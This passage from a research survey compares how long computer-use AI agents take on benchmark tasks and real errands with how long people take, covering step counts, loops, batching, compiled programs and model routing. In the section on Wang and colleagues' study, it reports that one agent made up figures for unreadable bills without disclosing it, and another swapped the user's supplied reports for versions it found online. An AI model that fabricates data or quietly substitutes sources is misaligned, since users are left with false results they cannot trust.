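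This comparison leaves out every task on which more reasoning turned a failure into a success, so it can't measure the main benefit of higher effort. It does show that the extra time is wasted on some tasks. An agent that could recognise those tasks in advance would save time by using low effort on them. The results for Muse Spark come from only two tasks and show no clear pattern.

### The same model in two harnesses

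A model's time also depends on the harness around it. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on the same 50 OSWorld tasks, first with an agent that calls the model directly through OpenAI's API and then with Codex.

| Effort | Harness | Score | Mean time | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Direct | 61.8% | 74 s | 10.1 | 1,063 |
| | Codex | 75.6% | 145 s | 7.2 | 3,191 |
| Medium | Direct | 75.6% | 119 s | 14.4 | 1,751 |
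| | Codex | 67.6% | 189 s | 9.5 | 4,524 |
| High | Direct | 81.6% | 161 s | 18.3 | 3,358 |
| | Codex | 79.6% | 325 s | 15.6 | 8,637 |

Codex took fewer steps than the direct agent at every setting, but it was 1.6 to 2 times as slow and generated more than 2.5 times as many tokens. One likely reason is that Codex had to write out commands to reach the desktop through a separate connection, while the direct agent could return actions in a standard format. The two harnesses also manage their histories differently, so the comparison can't isolate one cause.

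At low effort, Codex took longer than the direct agent but scored much higher, at 75.6%. The direct agent reached the same score at medium effort and finished 26 seconds sooner than Codex did at low effort. Someone who compared the harnesses only at low effort could wrongly conclude that Codex was worth the extra time.

GPT-6 Astra's low-effort OSWorld times come from Codex. If the direct agent sped up Astra as much as it did Luna, the average task would take between 44 and 56 seconds. But Astra may use Codex more efficiently than Luna does, and its score could also change.

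## Extra steps, retries and loops

An agent that completes each step quickly can still be slow if it takes too many steps. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out a short sequence of steps for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks and compared agents' runs with it.

### The fewest steps a task needs

Two computer science graduate students built the routes by hand. Most OSWorld tasks come with a source, such as a forum thread that explains how to change a browser setting. The students translated those instructions into the clicks and keystrokes that OSWorld allows. If a task had no source, or an ambiguous one, they worked out the steps themselves and compared them with the benchmark's solution. They then reviewed each other's routes and carried them out on the OSWorld desktop to confirm that each passed the checking script.

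The routes suit an ordinary user who knows the program. They include keyboard shortcuts, but use scripts only in operating-system tasks or where the source recommends one.

Each task has two step counts. The single-action count treats every action as a step. The grouped count combines actions that a user could perform correctly from the same screenshot. Selecting a cell, typing a formula and filling the column form one group, because everything needed is already on the screen. Opening a dialog ends a group, because its buttons aren't visible yet. The table gives the average counts for each application, and the last column divides the single-action count by the grouped count.

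| Application | Single actions | Groups | Actions per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 4.9 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 9.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| VS Code (code editor) | 6.3 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 9.0 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| VLC (media player) | 6.3 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| GIMP (image editor) | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 8.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Chrome (browser) | 6.8 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
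| LibreOffice Calc | 13.6 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

Grouping helps most in Calc, where most of the work happens on one visible sheet. It hardly helps in Thunderbird, probably because many actions there open a new window or menu. With the nine applications weighted equally, the average is 7.7 actions and 5.2 groups per task. Tasks that combine several programs aren't in the table and probably need more.

An agent can finish in fewer steps than these counts by editing a file with a script. A newcomer would rarely match them, however, because the routes include no steps for exploring an unfamiliar menu. The first set of routes predates the July 2025 correction of OSWorld, so some may no longer fit their tasks exactly.

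### The Weighted Efficiency Score

A raw step count would favour an agent that gives up after two steps over one that succeeds in ten. Abhyankar and colleagues therefore designed the Weighted Efficiency Score (WES), which has one part for successes and one for failures:

$$\text{WES}^{+} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,\frac{e_t}{a_t} \qquad\qquad \text{WES}^{-} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (1-r_t)\,\frac{a_t}{S}$$

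Here *n* is the number of tasks, and *r* is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it failed. The human route has *e* steps, the agent took *a* steps, and the step limit is *S*. An agent that completes every task by the shortest route has a positive score of 1. An agent that fails every task after using all its steps has a negative score of −1.

In this invented example, an agent attempts four tasks with a limit of 50 steps.

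| Task | Steps in route | Steps taken | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | Completed | 6 ÷ 6 = 1.00 |
| B | 6 | 24 | Completed | 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25 |
| C | 8 | 10 | Failed | −10 ÷ 50 = −0.20 |
| D | 8 | 50 | Failed | −50 ÷ 50 = −1.00 |

The positive score is 1.25 ÷ 4, or 31%, and the negative score is −1.20 ÷ 4, or −0.30. The positive score is lower than the 50% success rate because task B took four times as many steps as it needed.

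### Where "2.7 to 4.3 times" comes from

The 2026 version of *OSWorld-Human* reports a much-quoted finding that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. The lower figure is a success rate of 41.4% divided by a positive score of 15.6%, which uses the single-action routes. The higher figure is the same success rate divided by a positive score of 9.6%, which uses the grouped routes. The range therefore reflects two ways of counting the necessary steps, not a difference in efficiency between agents.

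The result measures extra steps only indirectly, because the score falls both when an agent fails and when it takes extra steps. Dividing the success rate by the score removes the effect of failures only if both figures come from the same runs and each failed task counts as zero. Even then, the result is a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the tasks that the agent completed efficiently. In the invented example, the division gives 50 ÷ 31, or about 1.6, but the agent took 30 steps on the two tasks it completed, 2.5 times the 12 steps needed.

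The first version of the paper, from 2025, gave a range of 1.4 to 2.7. The next table shows the result of the same division for five of the 16 agents in that version. It also shows an estimate of the average length of a failed run, based on the negative score, the success rate and the step limit.

| Agent | Success | Score, single | Score, grouped | Ratio, single | Ratio, grouped | Steps per failed run |
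|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | 23.7% | 14.3% | 1.8 | 3.0 | 38 of 100 |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 41.4% | 28.2% | 17.4% | 1.5 | 2.4 | 22 of 50 |
| InfantAgent | 35.3% | 13.3% | 8.2% | 2.7 | 4.3 | 17 of 50 |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 | 34.5% | 20.0% | 11.4% | 1.7 | 3.0 | 32 of 50 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 24.6% | 15.6% | 10.6% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 11 of 50 |

The range of 1.4 to 2.7 matches the single-action ratios of 15 of the 16 agents, all except Llama-3-70B, which completed only 1.6% of the tasks. If the range came from those ratios, the earlier headline figure covers many agents and one way of counting, while the later one covers one success rate and two ways of counting. The increase between them would therefore not be evidence that agents became less efficient.

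Both scores also fell by about 45% between the first version and the later one. In the first version, the scores beside the 41.4% success rate were 28.2% and 17.4%, which give ratios of 1.5 and 2.4. Because both scores fell by the same proportion, the likely cause is a change in the scoring or in the count of the agent's steps, rather than in how the students grouped actions. Both versions support the finding that agents took more steps than they needed on tasks they completed, but neither establishes how many more.

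The ratios also leave out failed runs, where agents could take far more steps. By the estimate in the table, Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 averaged 32 steps per failed run, about four times the 7.7 actions in an average route. UI-TARS-72B-DPO averaged only 11, so it lost less time on each one, but it completed far fewer tasks.

For web controls such as date pickers, Guan and colleagues compared the number of steps in each agent run with the number in a human recording of the same task. The median ratio of agent steps to human steps was 1.0 for agents that used an accessibility tree or a screenshot with marks on the clickable elements, so on a typical task they took no more steps than the person.

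Extra steps were more common in other configurations. GPT-5 mini, working from plain screenshots, averaged 3.6 times as many steps as people took, and one task in ten took at least nine times as many. It completed 48.9% of the tasks, but only 19.0% within the human number of steps. Gemini 3 Flash, using a harness for operating websites called Browser-Use, completed 95.2%, but only 56.1% within the human number of steps, even though each of its steps could contain up to four actions.

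Extra steps can also explain only a little of the time difference in these results. The fastest configuration used marked screenshots, one of the two modes with a median step ratio of 1.0, but still took 3.7 times as long as people. The slowest, GPT-5 mini with plain screenshots, took 21.5 times as long and averaged 71.8 seconds per successful task. It took 3.6 times as many steps as people, so each step probably took about six times as long as a person's.

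### How a missed click becomes a loop

The clearest example of a loop in *OSWorld-Human* is GTA1's failed attempt to make Bing the browser's default search engine. One 18-step loop took 27 minutes, and the agent wasted 72 steps in all, which would take nearly two hours at that pace. The average route for a Chrome task has 6.8 actions, which a practised person could do in about 18 seconds according to the keystroke-level model.

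A loop can start with a small grounding error. The planning model outputs an instruction to click a button, and the grounding model returns coordinates just outside the button. The click does nothing, so the next screenshot looks the same as the last. The planning model processes the whole history again and often outputs the same instruction in almost the same words. The grounding model then has almost the same input, so it is likely to return the same wrong coordinates.

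When an agent repeats a step because a click missed its target, most of the lost time goes to planning and judging. A timing trace records the time under those two activities, although the missed click caused it. The failed attempts also stay in the history, so later calls have more input to process.

Grounding's share of GTA1's time rose from 2% to 12% when Abhyankar and colleagues included the steps wasted by grounding errors. If those steps split their time between stages in the usual way, the combined share of planning and judging would fall from 97% to about 87%. Better grounding would therefore have saved GTA1 about a tenth of its time, five times the unadjusted figure. Most of the planning time, however, was unrelated to missed clicks.

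Loops took up a much larger share of the runs that went badly. In long runs that ended in failure, 66% of the steps were wasted, though the agent might still have failed without those steps.

Agents recovered in 54% of cases. That may be enough for a short task with one mistake, but an agent has more chances to get stuck in a long task. If an agent had a 54% chance of recovering each time, it would recover from all three problems in about 16% of runs that had three.

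These agents date from 2025. In the more recent *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), people divided each task into subgoals, the intermediate results needed to complete it, and judged agents' runs step by step. The runs averaged 55.1 steps. The judges found that 59.8% of steps advanced a subgoal and 10.6% completed one. About 30% of steps did neither if these groups don't overlap, or about 40% if the first group includes the second.

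| What happened to the subgoal | Share of subgoals | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed it | 65.3% | 6.2 |
| Agent made progress but did not complete it | 8.4% | 18.7 |
| Agent made no progress, though it was feasible | 1.1% | 10.5 |
| Agent attempted it, but it was infeasible | 2.0% | 18.8 |
| Agent never attempted it | 23.1% | None |

Agents spent about three times as many steps on a subgoal they left half-finished as on one they completed. Multiplying each share of subgoals by its average number of steps suggests that about a third of all steps went into subgoals that agents attempted but never completed, although these were only 11.5% of subgoals. Some of those steps may have been reasonable exploration rather than retries, but agents in 2026 could still work for a long time without getting a result.

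### How often agents and people correct mistakes

Retrying the same action is different from noticing a mistake and fixing it. *OSWorld 2.0* divided runs into five-step windows to measure how much of their budget agents spent on each kind of activity. Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% for every model tested, which would be fewer than 21 steps in a 300-step run. Claude Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and roughly 3% on repair, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent close to 3% on each.

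Plain repetition was rarer still, and almost never exceeded 2% of the budget. Switching back and forth between writing code and using the graphical interface was a more common form of waste in the weaker models. It accounted for 24% of MiniMax M3's activity and 18% of Qwen 3.7-Plus's. MiniMax M3 also scored zero on 45% of the tasks, compared with 19% for GPT-5.5, which mostly kept to code. The comparison uses only one run per model, and the switching may not have caused the low scores, since a weak model may switch methods because it is already failing.

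In several cases the agents saw a problem and left it, so the small amount of correction doesn't mean that they made few mistakes. In a purchase-order task, for example, new messages changed the budget and the approved vendors after the agent had made its first decisions, and it often failed to revise those decisions fully. In the expense-claim task, an agent checked the bank charges but submitted a report that could still contain wrong fields or incomplete documents.

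An agent that fails to correct a mistake can also look faster, because it stops sooner. More self-correction on these long tasks would probably raise both scores and task times, at least at first.

*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight sighted users, eight blind users with screen readers, and two agents on the same 30 tasks. One agent used a mouse and keyboard, and the other used a screen reader. The study found that agents made fewer corrections than people and were less likely to seek help or recover from problems, but it gives no overall correction rate.

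It does report how often an action had no recorded effect, which is a rough sign of failed clicks and keystrokes. Such actions were about as common for agents as for people. They made up 5.7% of actions for the mouse-and-keyboard agent and 4.3% for sighted users. With a screen reader, the rates were 16.7% for the agent and 21.1% for blind users, who used many of their keystrokes to explore the page. The mouse-and-keyboard agent also checked its work more often than sighted users did, so a lack of checking can't explain why it made fewer corrections.

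People may correct their input more than agents do partly because they make more small mistakes, such as typos. *Beyond Task Completion* tested people and agents on 84 tasks in text-based programs, and deletion made up 8.2% of human input and 0.9% of agent input. A person who mistypes a letter presses Backspace, but an agent usually enters a whole string without typos. The agent's mistakes are more likely to be in which text it enters or where, and deleting a character doesn't fix those.

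Corrections also take agents longer. Under the keystroke-level model, a person takes about 1.6 seconds to pause and press Backspace once. An agent that finds an error in a new screenshot needs at least one more step, which takes about 6 seconds for Claude Opus 5 and 15 for GPT-6 Astra at low effort. An agent could therefore spend as much time on corrections as a person, even if it makes far fewer of them.

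### Extra steps in the fastest models

The best models of 2026 take far fewer steps than the worst, but most still take more steps than the human routes. The table compares results from Aggarwal and colleagues with the human average of 5.2 groups and 7.7 actions per route.

| Configuration | Steps | Actions | Steps ÷ 5.2 | Actions ÷ 7.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 5.9 | 19.1 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
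| Claude Opus 5, low | 14.0 | 23.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 16.6 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, low | 39.5 | 40.3 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, xhigh | 66.5 | 200.5 | 12.7 | 25.9 |

These ratios are rough. The agents worked on 50 tasks from the corrected benchmark, while the route averages come from a different set that excludes tasks combining several programs. If the 50 tasks need more actions on average than the tasks in that set, the true ratios are lower. The agents' counts also include waits and failed attempts.

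Astra used about 2.5 times as many actions as the routes but hardly any more steps, because it put several actions into each step. If it had taken exactly 5.2 steps at the same speed, its mean task time would have fallen from 89.5 seconds to about 80. A practised person would need roughly 16 seconds for a typical OSWorld task, about 74 seconds less than Astra's mean. Extra steps therefore explain only about 10 seconds of that gap, and retries explain no more than that unless repeated actions also made individual steps slower.

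Repeated tests also suggest that Astra rarely got stuck at random. When the team ran each task five times, the longest run typically took only one more step than the shortest. Frequent misclicks would have made the counts vary more, unless Astra made the same mistakes every time. Astra completed 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, so restarting a task rarely helped. It completed 87.2% of tasks in a single attempt and 88.0% when allowed five.

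Runs of the same task can differ in length even when no clicks fail. In the spreadsheet task of cleaning up film titles, Astra's five successful runs took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 steps. In the longest, it worked row by row and went back to a dialog for pasting values, while in the shortest it filled the whole range with one formula. The seven-step run took 57 seconds longer than the two-step run, or about 11 seconds per extra step. Astra could have avoided most of that time by choosing a better method at the start.

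Extra steps matter more for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At about six seconds per step, Claude would take 47 seconds for 7.7 steps, compared with its actual mean of 86. Gemini would take about 59 seconds instead of 127. Some of the extra steps may be retries and others may be checks or less direct methods, but the averages don't distinguish between them. Even without the extra steps, both would take at least about three times as long as a practised person.

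Retries are still a major cause of delay in weaker configurations. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for instance, was slower at low effort than at medium effort because it repeated so many failed actions. For the fastest models, the time each step takes now explains more of the gap with practised users than repeated mistakes do.

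## Fewer model calls per task

Because each step takes so long, an agent can save time by making fewer model calls. It can issue several actions at once, plan the whole task in advance, or write a program that replaces many clicks. It can also leave routine steps to a smaller, faster model. Most of these methods work only if the agent can predict what the software will do next.

### Which actions can share a screenshot

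Two actions can safely share a screenshot, as in the grouped OSWorld routes, if the agent doesn't need to see the result of the first to perform the second. According to *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), most agents choose each action from a screenshot taken before or at the start of their reasoning, and don't revise the decision if the screen then changes. Batching increases the risk of acting on an outdated screenshot because the last action relies on the same screenshot as the first. If a dialog opens after the second of five actions, the other three may go to the wrong window.

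*UFO2* (2025) describes a Windows agent that checks each action in a batch before carrying it out:

1. The model looks at the current window and predicts several actions, naming the control (such as a button or text box) for each.
2. Before each action, the software asks Windows' accessibility interface whether that control is still visible and enabled.
3. If it is, the software carries out the action and updates its information about the window. If it isn't, the software drops the rest of the batch and the model plans again.

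In one example, the model plans to click Paste, Quick Style and Grid Filled. After the second click, the Grid Filled control is no longer there, so the software stops. The agent has still completed two actions with one model call.

The check confirms that a control is available, but not that the earlier actions had the right effect. If the first click selects the wrong column, the Delete button will still be enabled. An agent that returns only screen coordinates has no named control to check.

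*Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024), a survey that now covers this system, credits it with halving the number of model calls. That figure doesn't measure time, and the system's other features could also reduce calls.

### What batching saved

Aggarwal and colleagues tested batching by running GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting twice on the same 50 OSWorld tasks. In one run, the model could batch actions as usual. In the other, the software rejected any request with more than one action and blocked further actions until the model retrieved a new screenshot.

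| | Batches allowed | One action per screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Mean time | 126.8 s | 182.7 s |
| Steps | 7.1 | 16.5 |
| Actions | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Tokens | 2,060 | 2,559 |

Batching cut the mean time by 31% without lowering the score. The number of steps fell by 57%, but the remaining steps took about 18 seconds each instead of 11, so each step avoided saved about 6 seconds.

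The difference is far too large to be chance, because repeated runs of Astra at low effort varied by only about 2 seconds. But it may slightly overstate the benefit of batching, since the restricted agent could lose time whenever the software rejected a request.

The results for Kimi K3 are harder to interpret because both versions tested could batch actions. The team compared one tool call per response with several, but a single call could contain a block of code with many clicks and keystrokes.

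| Effort | Tool calls per response | Score | Mean time | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One | 71.6% | 177 s | 8.1 | 3,171 |
| | Several | 73.6% | 150 s | 5.7 | 1,865 |
| High | One | 81.6% | 305 s | 8.9 | 7,567 |
| | Several | 79.6% | 358 s | 8.8 | 7,125 |
| Max | One | 85.6% | 606 s | 12.2 | 14,359 |
| | Several | 89.6% | 444 s | 11.7 | 10,435 |

Allowing several calls saved time at low and max effort but added 53 seconds at high effort. It removed many steps only at low effort. At max effort, time and token count both fell by 27%, so most of the saving probably came from shorter output.

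At high effort, Kimi took longer with batching even though it used slightly fewer steps and tokens. Slower servers could explain that, so the result is weak evidence that batching caused the delay. The two-point drop in score is one task out of 50.

Developers can also train a model to batch actions. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's MAI-UI team, describes a model that can return either one action or an ordered sequence, and can mix clicks with typed commands. More than 40% of its outputs on computer-use tasks were batches. On OSWorld 2.0, the model took 58% fewer steps than MiniMax M3 and 22% fewer than Qwen 3.7 Plus, and earned a higher partial score than either. These are different models, so batching may account for only part of the difference.

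### Planning once and stopping early

Liu and colleagues' agent, OSExpert, explores an application in advance by following one path through the interface as far as it can. It then restarts the application, replays the actions that lead to another path and tries that one. A feedback model checks whether the agent has found a working function, should continue or has made an error. If the agent still fails after a set number of retries (four in the tests), it records the function as one it can't perform.

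When a task arrives, a small language model trained on the saved procedures writes the whole plan in one call. This avoids repeated planning, but the agent still calls another model to choose each action from the screen. If the plan fails, the agent returns to planning step by step, with relevant procedures added to its prompt.

OSExpert also stops at once on requests that match a recorded failure, and this early stop saved much more time than the planner. The full system took 34 seconds on average across the six groups of tasks in OSExpert-Eval, compared with 40 seconds without the planner and 80 without the early stop. The planner's saving ranged from 2 to 14 seconds across the groups and averaged 6, less than the figure of about 10 seconds that Liu and colleagues give.

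Giving up early is useful to someone who can then do the task another way, but it doesn't make the completed tasks any faster.

Stopping early can also be a mistake, because a recorded failure may mean only that the agent explored badly. If so, it will refuse tasks it could have completed. Exploration also takes a lot of time in large applications with deep menus, and frequent software updates could make the saved procedures out of date.

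### Compiling a task into a program

An agent can avoid many more calls by writing one program for the whole task. Winston, Wang and colleagues built a system that does this for websites and described it in *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. "JIT" stands for "just in time", a programming term for translating code immediately before running it.

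The system first turns recordings of earlier tasks into reusable tools, such as one that lists restaurants and one that adds an item to a cart. Each tool has a precondition, which must be true before it runs, and a postcondition, which should be true afterwards. For example, a tool that lists a restaurant's dishes might require that restaurant's page to be open.

For a new task, several copies of a language model write candidate programs in parallel. The system follows each program from start to finish and rejects it if any tool's precondition wouldn't hold at that point. The model can then revise the rejected program. The system gives each valid program an estimated cost and runs the cheapest:

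$$\text{cost} = \sum_{c} C_c \, 10^{d_c}$$

Here *c* is a tool call or model call in the program, *C* is its basic cost, and *d* is the number of loops it sits inside. Suppose *C* is 1 for a tool call and 10 for a model call. A program that fetches a menu and then asks a model about each dish in a loop would total 1 + 10 × 10 = 101. One that fetches the menu and sorts the prices with ordinary code would total 1. The formula steers the system away from repeated model calls, though it doesn't predict a time in seconds.

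The team tested this on 37 tasks across five web applications, using three models. The comparison system, Browser-Use, calls a model before each action.

| System | Mean time |
|---|---|
| Browser-Use | 122.1 s |
| Browser-Use with the saved tools | 80.1 s |
| Compiled program | 11.7 s |

Accuracy also rose by 28 percentage points compared with plain Browser-Use. The choice of program made a large difference to running time, since the slowest valid programs averaged 61.7 seconds. But a few tasks account for much of that difference, and on a typical task the slowest program took only 1.8 times as long as the fastest.

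The tenfold speedup comes from a comparison with a fairly weak agent. When Winston and colleagues gave the newer GPT-5.4 the same saved tools on 27 of the tasks, it took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long as the compiled programs, with similar accuracy. This range is a better estimate of the speedup from compiling when an agent already has a strong model and good tools.

The saving also depends on how much judgement a task needs while it runs. Tasks on a discussion site averaged 4.3 seconds because the programs rarely had to call a model. Tasks on a shopping site averaged 15.5 seconds, partly because a model still had to decide which product matched the request.

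Creating the tools takes 25 to 90 minutes per application. They save 110 seconds per task compared with Browser-Use, so someone would need to run between 14 and 49 tasks in that application to recover the time. A redesigned page can break a tool. The system detects this when a condition fails, and it plans again without that tool. CAPTCHAs can also make a condition fail, and the agent then has to use slower, general-purpose actions.

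### Running parts of a task in parallel

The same paper describes a scheduler that chooses between three ways of running a task. The agent can work through it in order, divide independent parts among several workers, or have several workers attempt the whole task and keep the first result. The last method is called hedging.

To choose a method, the scheduler uses a model to predict which page elements the agent will need, then simulates each method repeatedly using recorded times for those elements. In the simulation, a divided task takes as long as its slowest part plus any work that must be done in order, while a hedged task takes as long as its fastest worker.

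| Method | GPT-4.1 time | GPT-4.1 accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Pro time | Gemini 2.5 Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 157.3 s | 58.0% | 129.6 s | 70.4% |
| Divided | 166.2 s | 67.9% | 148.5 s | 88.9% |
| Hedged | 130.3 s | 70.4% | 98.4 s | 71.6% |
| Scheduler's choice | 142.6 s | 77.8% | 109.9 s | 86.4% |

Hedging every time was fastest with both models. The scheduler took about 12 seconds longer but was more accurate. Dividing the work was slower on average than doing it in order, because many tasks were too simple to justify the overhead.

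Hedging would need extra safeguards outside a test environment. One task suited to it was forwarding two emails and deleting the originals. If several workers did this in a real account, the recipient could get each email more than once.

### A small model for routine steps

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute used by some model calls instead of removing them. A small model runs the task by default, and two lightweight text classifiers determine when it needs help from a large one.

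One classifier reads the small model's latest explanations and actions and estimates how likely the model is to be stuck. If the estimate passes a threshold, the large model takes the next step. The other classifier also reads the user's request and looks for milestones, such as reaching the right settings page. At each milestone, a stronger model compares the current screenshot with the one from the last milestone and checks that the agent is still doing what the user asked. If the check fails, the large model takes over.

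The headline 45.8% reduction in latency is in the time per request, not per task. The table below shows the OSWorld results behind this figure. The last column multiplies the time per request by the number of steps to give a rough model time per task.

| Models | Time per request | Steps | Success | Model time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B (small) | 2.6 s | 30.9 | 43.3% | 80 s |
| Kimi K2.5 (large) | 8.3 s | 22.4 | 60.1% | 186 s |
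| Both | 4.5 s | 25.2 | 58.2% | 113 s |

The combination took more steps than the large model alone, so the estimated saving per task is 39%. If each step also includes 2.5 seconds for the standard pause and screenshot, the saving falls to 27%. The success rate was also slightly lower.

The benefit depends on how often the small model can complete a step without the large one. With EvoCUA-8B as the small model, the large model handled about 40% of steps. With the weaker Qwen3-VL-8B, the large model handled 63%, and the time per request rose to 6.5 seconds.

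Wei and colleagues tested the classifiers against labels from a larger language model. The one for stuck agents found 92% of the labelled cases, and 91% of its alerts were correct. The milestone classifier found only 65% of milestones, and about four in ten of its alerts were false. A false alert wastes a call to the stronger model, while a missed milestone lets the agent continue in the wrong direction. Even so, checking at fixed intervals cost more and had a lower success rate (55.1%) than checking at predicted milestones.

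### Code in place of clicks

Many applications have an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other software can use to control them. One command can replace a long series of clicks. The agent in *UFO2* uses an API command when a suitable one is available and goes back to clicking if the command fails. Someone has to register the commands for each application first, and missing permissions can block them.

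An agent can also write its own code to edit files directly. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that mostly worked this way with people on the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The tasks included checking attendance data and designing a company's web page.

For each task, the team hired three freelancers with relevant professional experience, which gave 48 recordings. The freelancers could use any software, including AI tools. Four agent configurations (ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the coding agent OpenHands with each of two models) also attempted every task, which gave another 64 recordings.

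Agents took 88.6% less time than people overall. On tasks that both completed, the saving was almost the same (88.3%), making agents about eight and a half times as fast. This suggests that little of the overall saving came from agents giving up early. The paper's introduction gives a range of 88.3% to 96.6%, but the higher figure is the reduction in the number of actions, not in time.

Agents used programs in 93.8% of their work, even for slides and logos. But their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and some failures were hard to notice. One agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another had trouble reading the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched for versions online. Agents also misread instructions, made calculation errors and failed to convert files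 into the formats people use.

People sometimes did more than the task required, which probably explains some of the extra time they took. They formatted documents carefully, and two of the three freelancers who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops. All the agents' versions worked only on laptops.

Suppose a job takes a person 100 minutes and an agent 12. If the agent fails half the time and the person then starts again, the job takes an average of 62 minutes, plus time for checking. Checking the agent's figures against the original bills, to catch any it made up, could use up much of the 38 minutes saved. In the study, freelancers who used AI tools to automate a whole task took 17.7% longer than those who worked without AI, partly because they had to check and debug the results. Those who used AI for individual steps were 24.3% faster.

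Dividing the work between a person and an agent can avoid some of these failures. In one data analysis task, Manus couldn't navigate to the right files. When a person collected the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and the job took 68.7% less time than a person working alone.

### Why agents can be both slower and faster than people

The amount of work an agent can do with each action is the main difference between an 88% time saving and the result in OSExpert-Eval, where agents took roughly 5 to 50 times as long as experts.

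In the study by Wang and colleagues, people averaged 981 actions per task and agents averaged 34. The counts aren't fully comparable, because a person may type a phrase in one action while an agent writes an entire file. Those larger actions are also why the agents were fast. If a person took 3 seconds per action and an agent took 15, the person would still need about 49 minutes and the agent only about eight and a half.

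Short graphical tasks offer few chances to cut model calls, since a practised person can finish some of them in about the time Astra takes for one step.

Writing code doesn't help much when a task depends on precise mouse movements or judging an image. CoAct-1, one of the two slowest systems on OSExpert-Eval, can both write code and click, but it completed none of the tasks that needed fine control in an image editor.

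## Time in ordinary use

Most benchmarks run agents on prepared machines, where they rarely have to log in, get past a security check or wait for someone to approve a purchase. In ordinary use, these delays can take longer than the agent's own steps. The evidence is limited because it comes mainly from one user study and from journalists who timed a few errands.

### Errands in 2025

The clearest comparison from 2025 is a grocery order. In *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, Lee (2025) gave a list of 16 items to Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI had released that January. Operator put 13 of them in the cart on its first attempt. The site logged it out partway through the second. Filling the cart took more than 30 minutes and several interventions.

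Lee ordered the same items by hand in under four minutes, or about 15 seconds per item, so the agent took at least seven and a half times as long. The list was based on one Lee uses for real shopping, so the four minutes is probably a practised shopper's time.

Other tests from that year give the agent's time but not a person's. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* describes using Operator to prepare a school curriculum. Futurism's *Double Agent* quotes OpenAI's Isa Fulford on ordering cupcakes with ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor. Ars Technica's *We let OpenAI’s “Agent Mode” surf the web for us* covers the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and SmartMania's *AI prohlížeče slibují revoluci, realita ale děsí* gives times for three of its tasks.

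| Agent | Task | Agent's time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Fill a cart with 16 groceries | Over 30 min | Filled, with several interventions |
| Operator | Prepare a curriculum | About 8 min | Acceptable, but ordinary ChatGPT was quicker |
| ChatGPT agent | Order cupcakes | Almost an hour | Fulford still found it easier than ordering by hand |
| Atlas | Copy contacts from emails to a spreadsheet | 7 min | 12 rows, then a session limit |
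| Atlas | Choose an electricity plan | 8 min | A poor choice for an average household |
| Atlas | Download game demos | 10 min | None, because the agent went in circles |

These times are for products that OpenAI has since replaced or withdrawn. OpenAI moved Operator into ChatGPT agent, according to its *Introducing Operator*, and then replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, according to Quick Online Tips' *How to Use ChatGPT Agent in 2026* (2026). It withdrew its Atlas browser after ten months, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*.

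### Errands in 2026

Lega Nerd's *Cosa succede quando dai il pieno controllo di Chrome ad un agente* (February 2026) reported tests of Auto Browse, Google's agent in Chrome. The agent played the number puzzle 2048 for about 20 minutes and made 149 moves, or one every 8 seconds. Each move takes one press of an arrow key. The keystroke-level model gives 1.6 seconds for a pause and a key press, so a quick player could make 149 moves in about four minutes, though a careful player would take longer. Auto Browse also found an energy plan and downloaded the documents in a few minutes.

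In TechRadar's *I tried Meta's new Muse AI agent*, Meta's personal agent Muse, released in September 2026, took a couple of minutes to find a pair of shorts and about a minute to draft a reply to a power company. Muse can connect directly to services such as email, so it may have drafted the reply with little or no clicking. The reviewer didn't time how long either job takes by hand.

Clubic's *ChatGPT peut faire les courses à votre place* describes a second grocery test, from November 2026, in which a journalist used ChatGPT to move a shopping list from one French supermarket's website to another's. The process took about half an hour from writing the prompt to confirming the order, and the journalist found no mistakes in the basket. Placing the same order by hand would have taken an estimated 20 minutes.

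An agent took about half an hour for each order, so the two tests don't show that agents became faster at shopping. The agent's time fell from more than 7.5 times the human time in Lee's test to 1.5 times in this one because the human time rose from four minutes to 20. The lists and shops were also different. The correct basket in the 2026 test is better evidence of progress.

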